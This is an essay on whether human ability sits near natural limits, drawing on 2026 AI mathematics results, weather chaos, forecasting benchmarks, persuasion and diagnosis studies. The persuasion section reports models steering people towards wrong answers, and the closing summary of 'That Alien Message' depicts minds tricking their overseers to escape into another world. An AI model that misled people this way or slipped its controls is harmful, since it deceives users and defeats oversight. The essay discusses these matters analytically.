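Mathematics suits training against a verifier better than any other serious subject. A computer can try a step in a proof and check whether it is valid without interacting with the outside world, just as it can check whether a move in Go is legal. Unlike Go, mathematics also has questions that people had failed to answer for decades. AI systems answered many of them in 2026, which gives an unusually direct test of whether the best human work was near the ceiling.

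### How Lean gives feedback

Lean is a proof checker and programming language in which people write mathematical claims and proofs. For example, a system might have to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. It enters the claim. Lean displays the assumptions, that *a* and *b* are even, and the goal, that *a* + *b* is even.
2. It replaces "even" with its definition, so that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. Lean checks this and displays a new goal, which is to find a whole number *k* with 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*.
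3. It proposes *k* = *m* + *n*. The goal becomes 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
4. It calls Lean's algebra routine, which confirms the equation. No goals remain.

If the system had proposed *k* = *mn* instead, the algebra routine would have failed with an error message pointing to that line, and the system could have gone back to step 2 and tried something else. At the end, a small core program rechecks the whole proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, however plausible it looks.

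Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and at each step only one of ten possible moves is valid. A system that found out only at the end whether its proof worked might need 10^20 attempts. If it found out after each move whether that move was valid, it would need to try at most 200 moves. Real proofs are harder than this because many valid moves don't lead to a proof, and Lean's feedback doesn't identify which ones.

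Checking also makes very long proofs possible. If a model gets each part of a proof right 99% of the time, it will complete a 1,000-part proof without errors about once in 23,000 attempts. With Lean, the model can find the ten or so faulty parts and redo them. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians also use proof checkers to split a problem into parts and confidently reassemble the solved ones.

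In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by October an OpenAI model had produced a 199-page proof about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, and that the proof checker Lean had confirmed it.

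Lean can't check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Somebody has to read the statement to check that, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long.

### From school exercises to famous conjectures

According to Leech and colleagues, every AI system struggled with primary school word problems five years before that proof. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

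Contest problems have known answers, and AI's move to problems without them began badly. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published, according to Live in the Future. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them. The main online catalogue of Erdős's problems lists about 1,000. People had solved some 380 of these by September 2025, and humans and AI systems solved roughly 50 more in early 2026, according to The Decoder. Several of those solutions were only a few pages long.

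Then came the well-known conjectures.

| 2026 | Problem | Open since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | false |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | false |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow | 2000, as a prize problem | a smooth flow can break down |
| October | Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | true |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | false |
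| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | true |
| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 1982 | false |

On 6 October, OpenAI also published 722 papers on 372 open problems, selected for the model's success on them from about 4,000 it had been given. Leech and colleagues report that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

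### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a taxi firm must assign each of its *n* drivers to days or nights, subject to conditions such as "Ana works days, or Ben works nights, or Carla works days". A rota meets a condition if at least one of the three parts is true. Deciding whether any rota meets every condition is a problem called 3-SAT. With 100 drivers there are 2^100 rotas, or about 10^30. Cleverer methods than checking every rota take about 1.31^*n* steps, which is roughly 500 billion for 100 drivers, but each extra driver still multiplies the number of steps by 1.31.

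In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, in the worst case, every method has some such multiplier above 1. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists came to rely on it, proving that many other problems are hard if it is true.

An internal Claude model refuted it on 16 October 2026. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose average multiplier per driver approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model found the core of the method in 14 million tokens of output with no human input, and people then helped it improve the presentation. An OpenAI model had independently found a similar result. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s that few people would connect with rotas.

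The discovery won't help the taxi firm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (here, drivers and conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

### Focused waves

When ripples on a pond converge on a point, they form a tall spike, but they can't stay focused, so the spike lasts only an instant. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, limits how large such spikes can be when we average over time as well as space.

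Mathematicians study this by splitting a wave into parts that travel along thin tubes. A spike forms only where many tubes pointing in different directions overlap in a small space. That connects the problem to the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle in every direction. In the plane, such a set can have as small an area as we like, but according to the conjecture, its dimension must equal that of the space around it. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing for waves on a flat surface in 2020, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

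In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI calls the new manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked outside experts to organise groups of mathematicians to work out what the proofs meant.

### Exotic spheres

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians define spheres of higher dimension in the same way. They distinguish two ways a space can match a sphere. A continuous match may stretch and crease the space but not tear it, and a smooth match may not crease it either. For example, the curve *y* = *x*³ matches the number line with itself continuously, but the reverse match, the cube root, has an infinitely steep slope at zero, so it isn't smooth there. Choosing another match easily avoids that crease. In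 1956 John Milnor discovered seven-dimensional spaces that have a continuous match with the seven-dimensional sphere but no smooth one.

Nobody knew whether four dimensions allowed such "exotic" spheres. Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in 1982, leaving the smooth version open. Mathematicians proposed many candidates, but several turned out to be ordinary spheres. To prove that a candidate is exotic, they needed an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, that differs between the candidate and the ordinary sphere.

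In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model found exotic four-dimensional spheres, and the manuscripts prove that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The model gave two proofs. One, which Lean has checked, uses equations related to magnetic monopoles. The other uses invariants called lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined in a 2022 paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the second proof followed a programme Morrison had helped to develop, and invited readers to use their own AI systems to check it in Lean.

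### New concepts or old ones combined?

Most of these results build heavily on human work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier work had prepared the way. The zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new result of the kind number theorists call a sieve.

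Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is the clearest account from someone whose own problem an AI solved. The problem concerns games in which two players can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. The goal is to determine how fast their chance of winning every copy of a game falls as they play more copies at once. Yuen proved a slow rate of decline in 2016, and an OpenAI model has now proved an exponential one. Yuen writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and adds techniques that specialists in two other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion".

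These cases don't refute Lerchner's abstraction barrier, because it allows a model to recombine human concepts without limit. But by the same standard, much of the best human mathematics would also count as recombination. When Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture, he completed a programme that Richard Hamilton had started twenty years earlier. If recombination is enough to solve problems that everyone had previously failed to solve, models could improve a great deal without crossing the barrier.

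The search for elliptic curves of high rank does seem to have stalled for lack of a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of fractional solutions. The record was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. It reached 32 in 2026 with the help of AI, after people and programs had searched roughly 10^19 curves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies invented in 2006. Neither people nor machines have shown any sign of finding a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks, or a proof that none exists.

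### Better thinking, faster thinking or more attempts?

The number of attempts mattered most for the elliptic curve records. It also contributed to OpenAI's bulk release, in which the model solved only about one in eleven of the problems it received. A mathematician with that success rate might solve nothing in a whole career, but a model that spends three hours on each problem can attempt eleven in a day and a half.

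A model can also try unpopular ideas, because an attempt takes only some computing time. Few computer scientists would have risked years on trying to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis when so much of their field assumed it was true.

The amount of thought alone can't explain that refutation, though. Fourteen million tokens is about 10.5 million words. Someone who thought at the speed of speech, 150 words a minute, would get through them in 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Specialists had far longer than that between them over the past 27 years. The comparison is crude, because people don't think only in words and Anthropic's figure may leave out failed runs. Even so, it suggests that the model's thoughts were better suited to the problem, perhaps because it knew so many distant fields. Experts also called the AI's method for the unit distance conjecture "clever"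 and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Yuen's experience also suggests that the quality of thought mattered. A month before the solution appeared, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress, although it was already fast and had broad knowledge. A better model then succeeded, though it may also have run for longer.

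In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If the proof is correct, it shows what machines can do with sheer capacity. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

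In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models couldn't yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then have produced many more results. He also noted that nearly all their most famous successes had been counterexamples. Two months later, a much larger batch of results appeared, and only 21% of them were counterexamples. His first argument is still partly supported, since the model failed on about 3,600 of the problems in that batch.

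The choice of measure matters here as much as it did for the taxi driver. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematicians seek understanding, not just answers, and that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need to ask. By that measure, a proof nobody can read in a lifetime adds little until someone finds its main ideas. Machines may get better at finding those ideas too, but a count of solved problems won't measure that improvement.

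### What no proof checker or program can do

Some limits in mathematics are themselves theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel considered any system of axioms and rules that a program could check and that covers ordinary arithmetic. He showed how to write a statement *G* that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved *G*, *G* would be false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove *G*, which makes *G* true. Adding *G* as an axiom doesn't remove the limit, because the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own.

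The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this puts people above machines, because we can see that *G* is true. But we can see it only if we know that the system proves no falsehoods. A machine that started from the same assumption could reach the same conclusion.

Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936. Some programs stop and others run for ever, and no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that ran the first on the second program's own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, stopping if the answer was "runs for ever" and looping if the answer was "stops". The first program would then be wrong about the second. Some questions in ordinary mathematics are cases of this halting problem. For example, a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that isn't the sum of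 two primes, will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

AI has already proved another such limit. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved the same for solutions in fractions, and this limit applies to the model too.

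These theorems rule out a single method that works in every case, but they rarely show whether a particular case can be solved. For instance, a patient schoolchild can find the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5 to the equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2.

### P versus NP and the worst case

Complexity theory studies how the time a computation takes grows with the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class in which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP because a rota is easy to check. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check.

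Lean can check a proof quickly, so if P equals NP, a program could also find any reasonably short proof in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length. Gödel raised this possibility in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves P versus NP open, because a method can beat exponential growth and still be too slow for P. For example, 2^√*n* grows more slowly than 1.31^*n* but eventually overtakes every fixed power of *n*. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, written shortly before the refutation, says the field has no viable approach to P versus NP and can't prove that 3-SAT and its relatives need more than about *n*² steps. So most of the limits complexity theorists discuss are conjectures. Gödel's and Turing's theorems can't be overturned, but a conjectured limit on what intelligence can do may only mean that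 nobody has found a way past it yet.

Even a proven limit of this kind would usually apply only to the worst case. According to notes for an MIT course, *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2018), programs often solve the general form of 3-SAT very efficiently in practice, though they fail on some real examples. Real rotas have a structure that programs can exploit. Once a program puts Ana on days, the conditions may force Ben on to nights and determine Carla's shift too. A firm can also relax a condition or accept a rota that breaks two. The main exceptions are problems that people make hard on purpose, such as codes, where an attacker has to find the exact key.

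### Limits that people and machines share

A theorem that limits every mind doesn't show that human minds are close to that limit. The speed of light limits both bicycles and rockets, and cyclists are far below it. The results of 2026 show that the best human mathematicians were well below what was possible in finding proofs.

The Busy Beaver puzzle gives a rough idea of where one limit shared by people and computers begins. It concerns Turing's simplest machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape and can be sorted by their number of internal states. Solving it for a given number of states requires working out which machines eventually stop if the tape starts blank. There are about 17 trillion machines with five states, and in 2024 an online group that included many amateurs finished settling them all. The slowest one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. In 2023, Johannes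 Riebel described a 745-state machine that never stops if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, though no proof from those axioms can show that it never stops. The limit for anyone working from these axioms begins somewhere between six states and 745. People have covered very little of the distance if it begins near 745, but they have already reached it if it begins at six, in which case no computer that relies on the same axioms will settle every six-state machine.

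## Weather, politics and persuasion: limits set by an unpredictable world

A mathematician can find everything needed for a proof in the problem and the axioms, but a weather forecaster also has to know the present state of the air, which nobody can measure exactly. In some systems, small measurement errors grow so fast that they limit how far ahead any mind could predict.

### How small errors grow

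The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this by accident. *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) describes how he was running a simplified weather model with 12 variables and decided to repeat one run in more detail. He typed in numbers from a printout that gave three decimal places, while the computer had stored six, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, but the gap between them doubled about every four days of simulated weather, and by the second month the two runs had nothing in common. Thirteen doublings turn an error of 0.000127 into one of about 1.

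Mathematicians call a system chaotic when tiny differences in its starting point grow like this. If errors double every *d* days, an error *e* becomes *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. The growth stops when the error is as large as the normal variation in the weather, as *Supervised machine learning to estimate instabilities in chaotic systems* (2022) explains, and by then the forecast is useless. Measurements that are *k* times better therefore extend the forecast by

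*d* × log₂ *k*

days. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better add about 20 days, and measurements a million times better add 40. Adding a whole year would take measurements about 10^55 times better.

Real forecasts seem to behave roughly like this. Using detailed weather models, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to five days, compared with the formula's 6.6 days. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the air and choose better places for the instruments, but could not work out digits that nobody had measured.

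### Lorenz's argument for a fixed horizon

If forecast errors double at a steady rate, better measurements always let us forecast a little further ahead. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. High and low pressure systems thousands of kilometres across last for days, while clouds change within minutes or hours. An error about one cloud soon grows into an error about a storm, and then about a whole weather system.

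Suppose an error takes five days to spread from systems 2,000 km across to systems 4,000 km across. Suppose also that each step takes 63% as long as the next one up, which is what standard turbulence theory implies when each step doubles the size. Then the time an error needs to climb from the very smallest scale is

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

The sum is finite although it has infinitely many terms. Someone who measured every disturbance down to 4 km across could already forecast 13.4 days ahead, and perfect measurements of everything smaller would add about three hours. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows more generally that the forecast horizon is strictly finite if the growth rate of errors rises fast enough as the errors get smaller.

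The conclusion depends on the 63%. If every step took the same time, the sum would have no limit and the forecast horizon could be extended indefinitely, though slowly. Which case applies depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread over large and small motions. Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich also argued in 2014 that butterflies don't matter in practice, because tiny percentage errors in measuring the largest weather systems harm forecasts just as much.

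### Tests with machine-learned weather models

Some AI systems now forecast the weather by learning from decades of past records instead of solving the equations of physics. They run quickly, and researchers can work backwards through them to find which starting conditions would have given a better forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) did this for the weather of 2020 with a model called GraphCast. Small changes to the starting conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for at least 33 days, more than twice the usual limit.

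These were meant to show that suitable starting conditions exist. They were not forecasts, because finding the adjustments required knowing what the weather later did. But an adjustment can also reduce error by cancelling a fault in the model. To check for this, the researchers gave the same starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, so part of the improvement was real, but much of it probably came from cancelling faults in the first model.

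A more basic objection is that such models may lack the butterfly effect. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather in 2023 with very small initial errors and found that it failed to reproduce the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this is a feature or a bug of accurate AI weather models. For Lorenz's question it is a serious defect, because a model without fast error growth at small scales can't show whether that growth imposes a limit. The 33-day result weakens the case for two weeks as a firm ceiling but doesn't establish a different one.

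### Are people already near the limit?

Elections and wars have no equations of motion, but tiny causes can also decide them. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A forecaster who gave Bush a 50% chance the night before might have been doing as well as anyone could.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that machines beat people at chess mainly because people are slow, and that speed matters in few real-world tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the remaining tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that comes from randomness in the task itself, and that human performance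 is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the familiar scale with mice at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence far above. Like Chollet, they credit most of humanity's abilities to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they count AI as one more tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

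This is partly a matter of definition, since a person can match any machine by having it do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly improve on the engine. Keeping control in that position depends on being able to tell good advice from bad, which owning the tool doesn't guarantee. Their prediction about forecasting is easier to test because it compares AI with people who have only simple tools.

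### Reading a forecasting score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of unusually accurate forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. His Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with them. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. In October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

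The real ceiling on ForecastBench is below 100, so everyone has less headroom than the apparent 31 points. The score is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If every question concerned an event with a true 70% chance, a perfect forecaster would say 70% each time. *B* would then be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, for a score of 54. Nobody knows the true chances of real events, so nobody knows whether the ceiling is 70 or 90.

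"True chance" also depends on what the forecaster knows. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A system that reads far more widely may avoid errors that are irreducible for someone who reads only English newspapers. De Neufville, who works with the company that built the forecaster, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people use judgement largely because they lack time for the full analysis, and that AI forecasters are well below their ceiling, since some still can't open certain web pages.

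### How the forecasting prediction has fared

When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. A year later, the leading model's squared error was 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

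The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. The results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into a typical forecast.

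| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' forecast where professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots lowered the team's score, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

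In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people working mostly alone, although teams forecast better. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. ForecastBench shows participants that price on half its questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on those questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and the best AI system, Cassi, came closest. Without the price, the organisers' basic models scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time.

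The superforecasters saw the market price too, so copying it can't explain why they and Cassi ended up level. Half of the market questions were nearly settled, with a price within five percentage points of certainty. Such questions leave little for anyone to add, so a test made up of them will make everybody look close to the ceiling.

So far the prediction has held, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. We would see this if both had reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, but also if AI were on its way past, and two seasons of near-equality can't distinguish these explanations. The systems closed most of the gap within about a year, and nothing in the scores yet shows why they should stop at the professionals' level.

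The best forecasters are clearly not near the limit on at least one subject, AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it had solved Navier–Stokes by September. That miss alone could be bad luck, but random errors should fall on both sides, and forecasters who always err in the same direction could do better by correcting for it.

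### Persuading people

Persuasion has no natural scale with a perfect score, so researchers can at best compare machines with people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most such tests require very little of the people being persuaded. In one, a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do anyway.

In the largest experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults changed after they talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views about 40% more than reading a short message it had written. A model that combined every feature the team found made models more persuasive moved people by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26. Tailoring the argument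 to the individual added little. Packing in factual claims worked better, but the models that did so most persuasively also got more of them wrong.

Opinions about candidates move less. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters, who shifted towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

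Neither experiment required participants to give anything up. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer with a quiz that paid people for right answers, so being misled cost them money. As they answered, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an amateur human persuader, who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer them. When arguing for wrong answers, the human persuaders lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and Claude, now an old model, lowered it by about 15.

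This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders had no training, while Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with trained people. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests, but neither do victims of fraud, and fraud is one of the main reasons to worry about machine persuasion.

A machine can also do more harm than the best confidence trickster without being more persuasive. If both succeed with one person in a thousand, a trickster who talks to ten people a day finds a victim every 100 days, while a machine that holds a million conversations a day finds a thousand victims daily. So even if the ceiling on persuading one person is near the human level, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the ceiling on persuading a population may be far above it.

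### Diagnosis with incomplete information

Doctors, like forecasters, decide with incomplete information, but they can ask for more. That makes diagnosis a useful test of whether mistakes come from missing facts or from using the available facts poorly. Microsoft published such a test in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient, which examinations and tests to order, and when to stop. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with earlier medical AI, which typically received all the findings at once.

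*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and internet search. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Korean article *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) also reports that physicians without references were right on 22% of the hard cases, and that the system spent less on tests than earlier systems.

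Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that a 2025 version of the test included only 21 doctors and didn't let them use books or consult colleagues. The 2026 figures partly address this objection, since reference materials closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap, though colleagues might close more of it. Park reports TechCrunch's objection that in real hospitals specialists or whole teams handle such cases, not generalists. Human doctors had also eventually solved every one of the journal's cases, which is why the test had answers to mark against.

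The test therefore shows much room for improvement over a single generalist, but none over medicine as a whole. The generalists could have asked for the same information as the machine, so most of their errors were avoidable. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports similar evidence from a separate study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. It suggests that such models may help most early on, when little information is available.

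Hospitals have been misled before by tools that scored well in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should show whether its system has similar problems.

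### Steering what nobody can foresee

An agent that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it keeps measuring and correcting the temperature. Suppose the errors in some chaotic system double every two days, and an agent checks the system daily and removes half the error each time. The error grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) between checks, so after each correction it is about 71% of what it was the day before. The agent can hold the system on course for years, although it couldn't predict where the system would drift in a month if left alone.

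Sensitivity to small causes can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel by using small, well-timed burns and the complicated gravity of the Earth and Moon. The 2000 presidential election in Florida was too close for anyone to call, but persuading 269 Bush voters there to switch to Gore would have changed who became president.

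Nobody could have known beforehand that 269 would be enough, so an agent that wanted to be sure would have had to aim for many more. Control also requires a means of acting. People can't steer the jet stream, however well they understand it, because they have nothing strong enough to push it with. In politics, a campaign that moves voters one way prompts its opponents to move them the other. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, and want society to concentrate on stopping those abilities from turning into power. On their account, safety depends on how well people restrict what AI systems can act on, and a ceiling on forecasting would not remove the need for those restrictions.

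Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. A forecaster with enough influence may be accurate partly because it causes what it predicts, and no one could tell this from its score.

To steer events well, an agent has to know what would happen if it acted differently, which is harder than knowing what will happen. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still think the systems trail the best people. History happens only once, so nobody can check most of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

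## Protein structures and AI research: how far thought can replace experiment

Laboratory scientists can often find a missing fact by running an experiment. Experiments take time and money, so a cleverer scientist would try to learn more from each one or do without some of them. There is a limit to how much anyone can save this way, and in simple cases we can calculate it.

### What good planning can save

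Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. Each test takes a week and gives a yes or a no. If she tests the compounds one at a time, she will need about 500 tests on average, which would take nearly ten years.

She could instead mix 512 of the compounds in one dish. The result gives her one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no test can provide on average. If she keeps halving the candidates this way, she needs only ten tests, like the perfect player in the guessing game with 1,024 candidates. Planning has cut the number of tests by a factor of about 50, and more intelligence can't cut it much further.

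She can still save time in other ways. If she numbers the compounds in binary, she can put every compound whose first digit is 1 in the first dish, every compound whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. She can then incubate all ten dishes in the same week, and the ten results give her the compound's number. If published research leaves only 16 plausible candidates, she needs just four tests. But if the compounds react with one another, she can't mix them, and without other information even a superintelligence would have to test each one separately.

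Waiting imposes a separate limit, which follows from Amdahl's law. If a project takes ten years, and everyone spends one of them waiting for cells to grow, faster thought can speed it up at most tenfold. It is hard to know how much of the waiting is unavoidable. For example, ten years of testing might have looked unavoidable until someone thought of mixing the compounds.

### "That Alien Message" and thinkism

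Two essays from 2008 give opposite impressions of how much a better mind could do with the same observations. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story about a human race with an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one bit per second. After seven weeks people have received 4.2 million bits, which form a single frame of video from a universe with different physics. The next frame arrives ten years later. They can predict the fifth frame almost exactly. Eventually they trick the slow-witted senders into connecting them to the senders' internet and mixing proteins that arrive by post, which gives the humans a foothold in the other universe. This takes the humans half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

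Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

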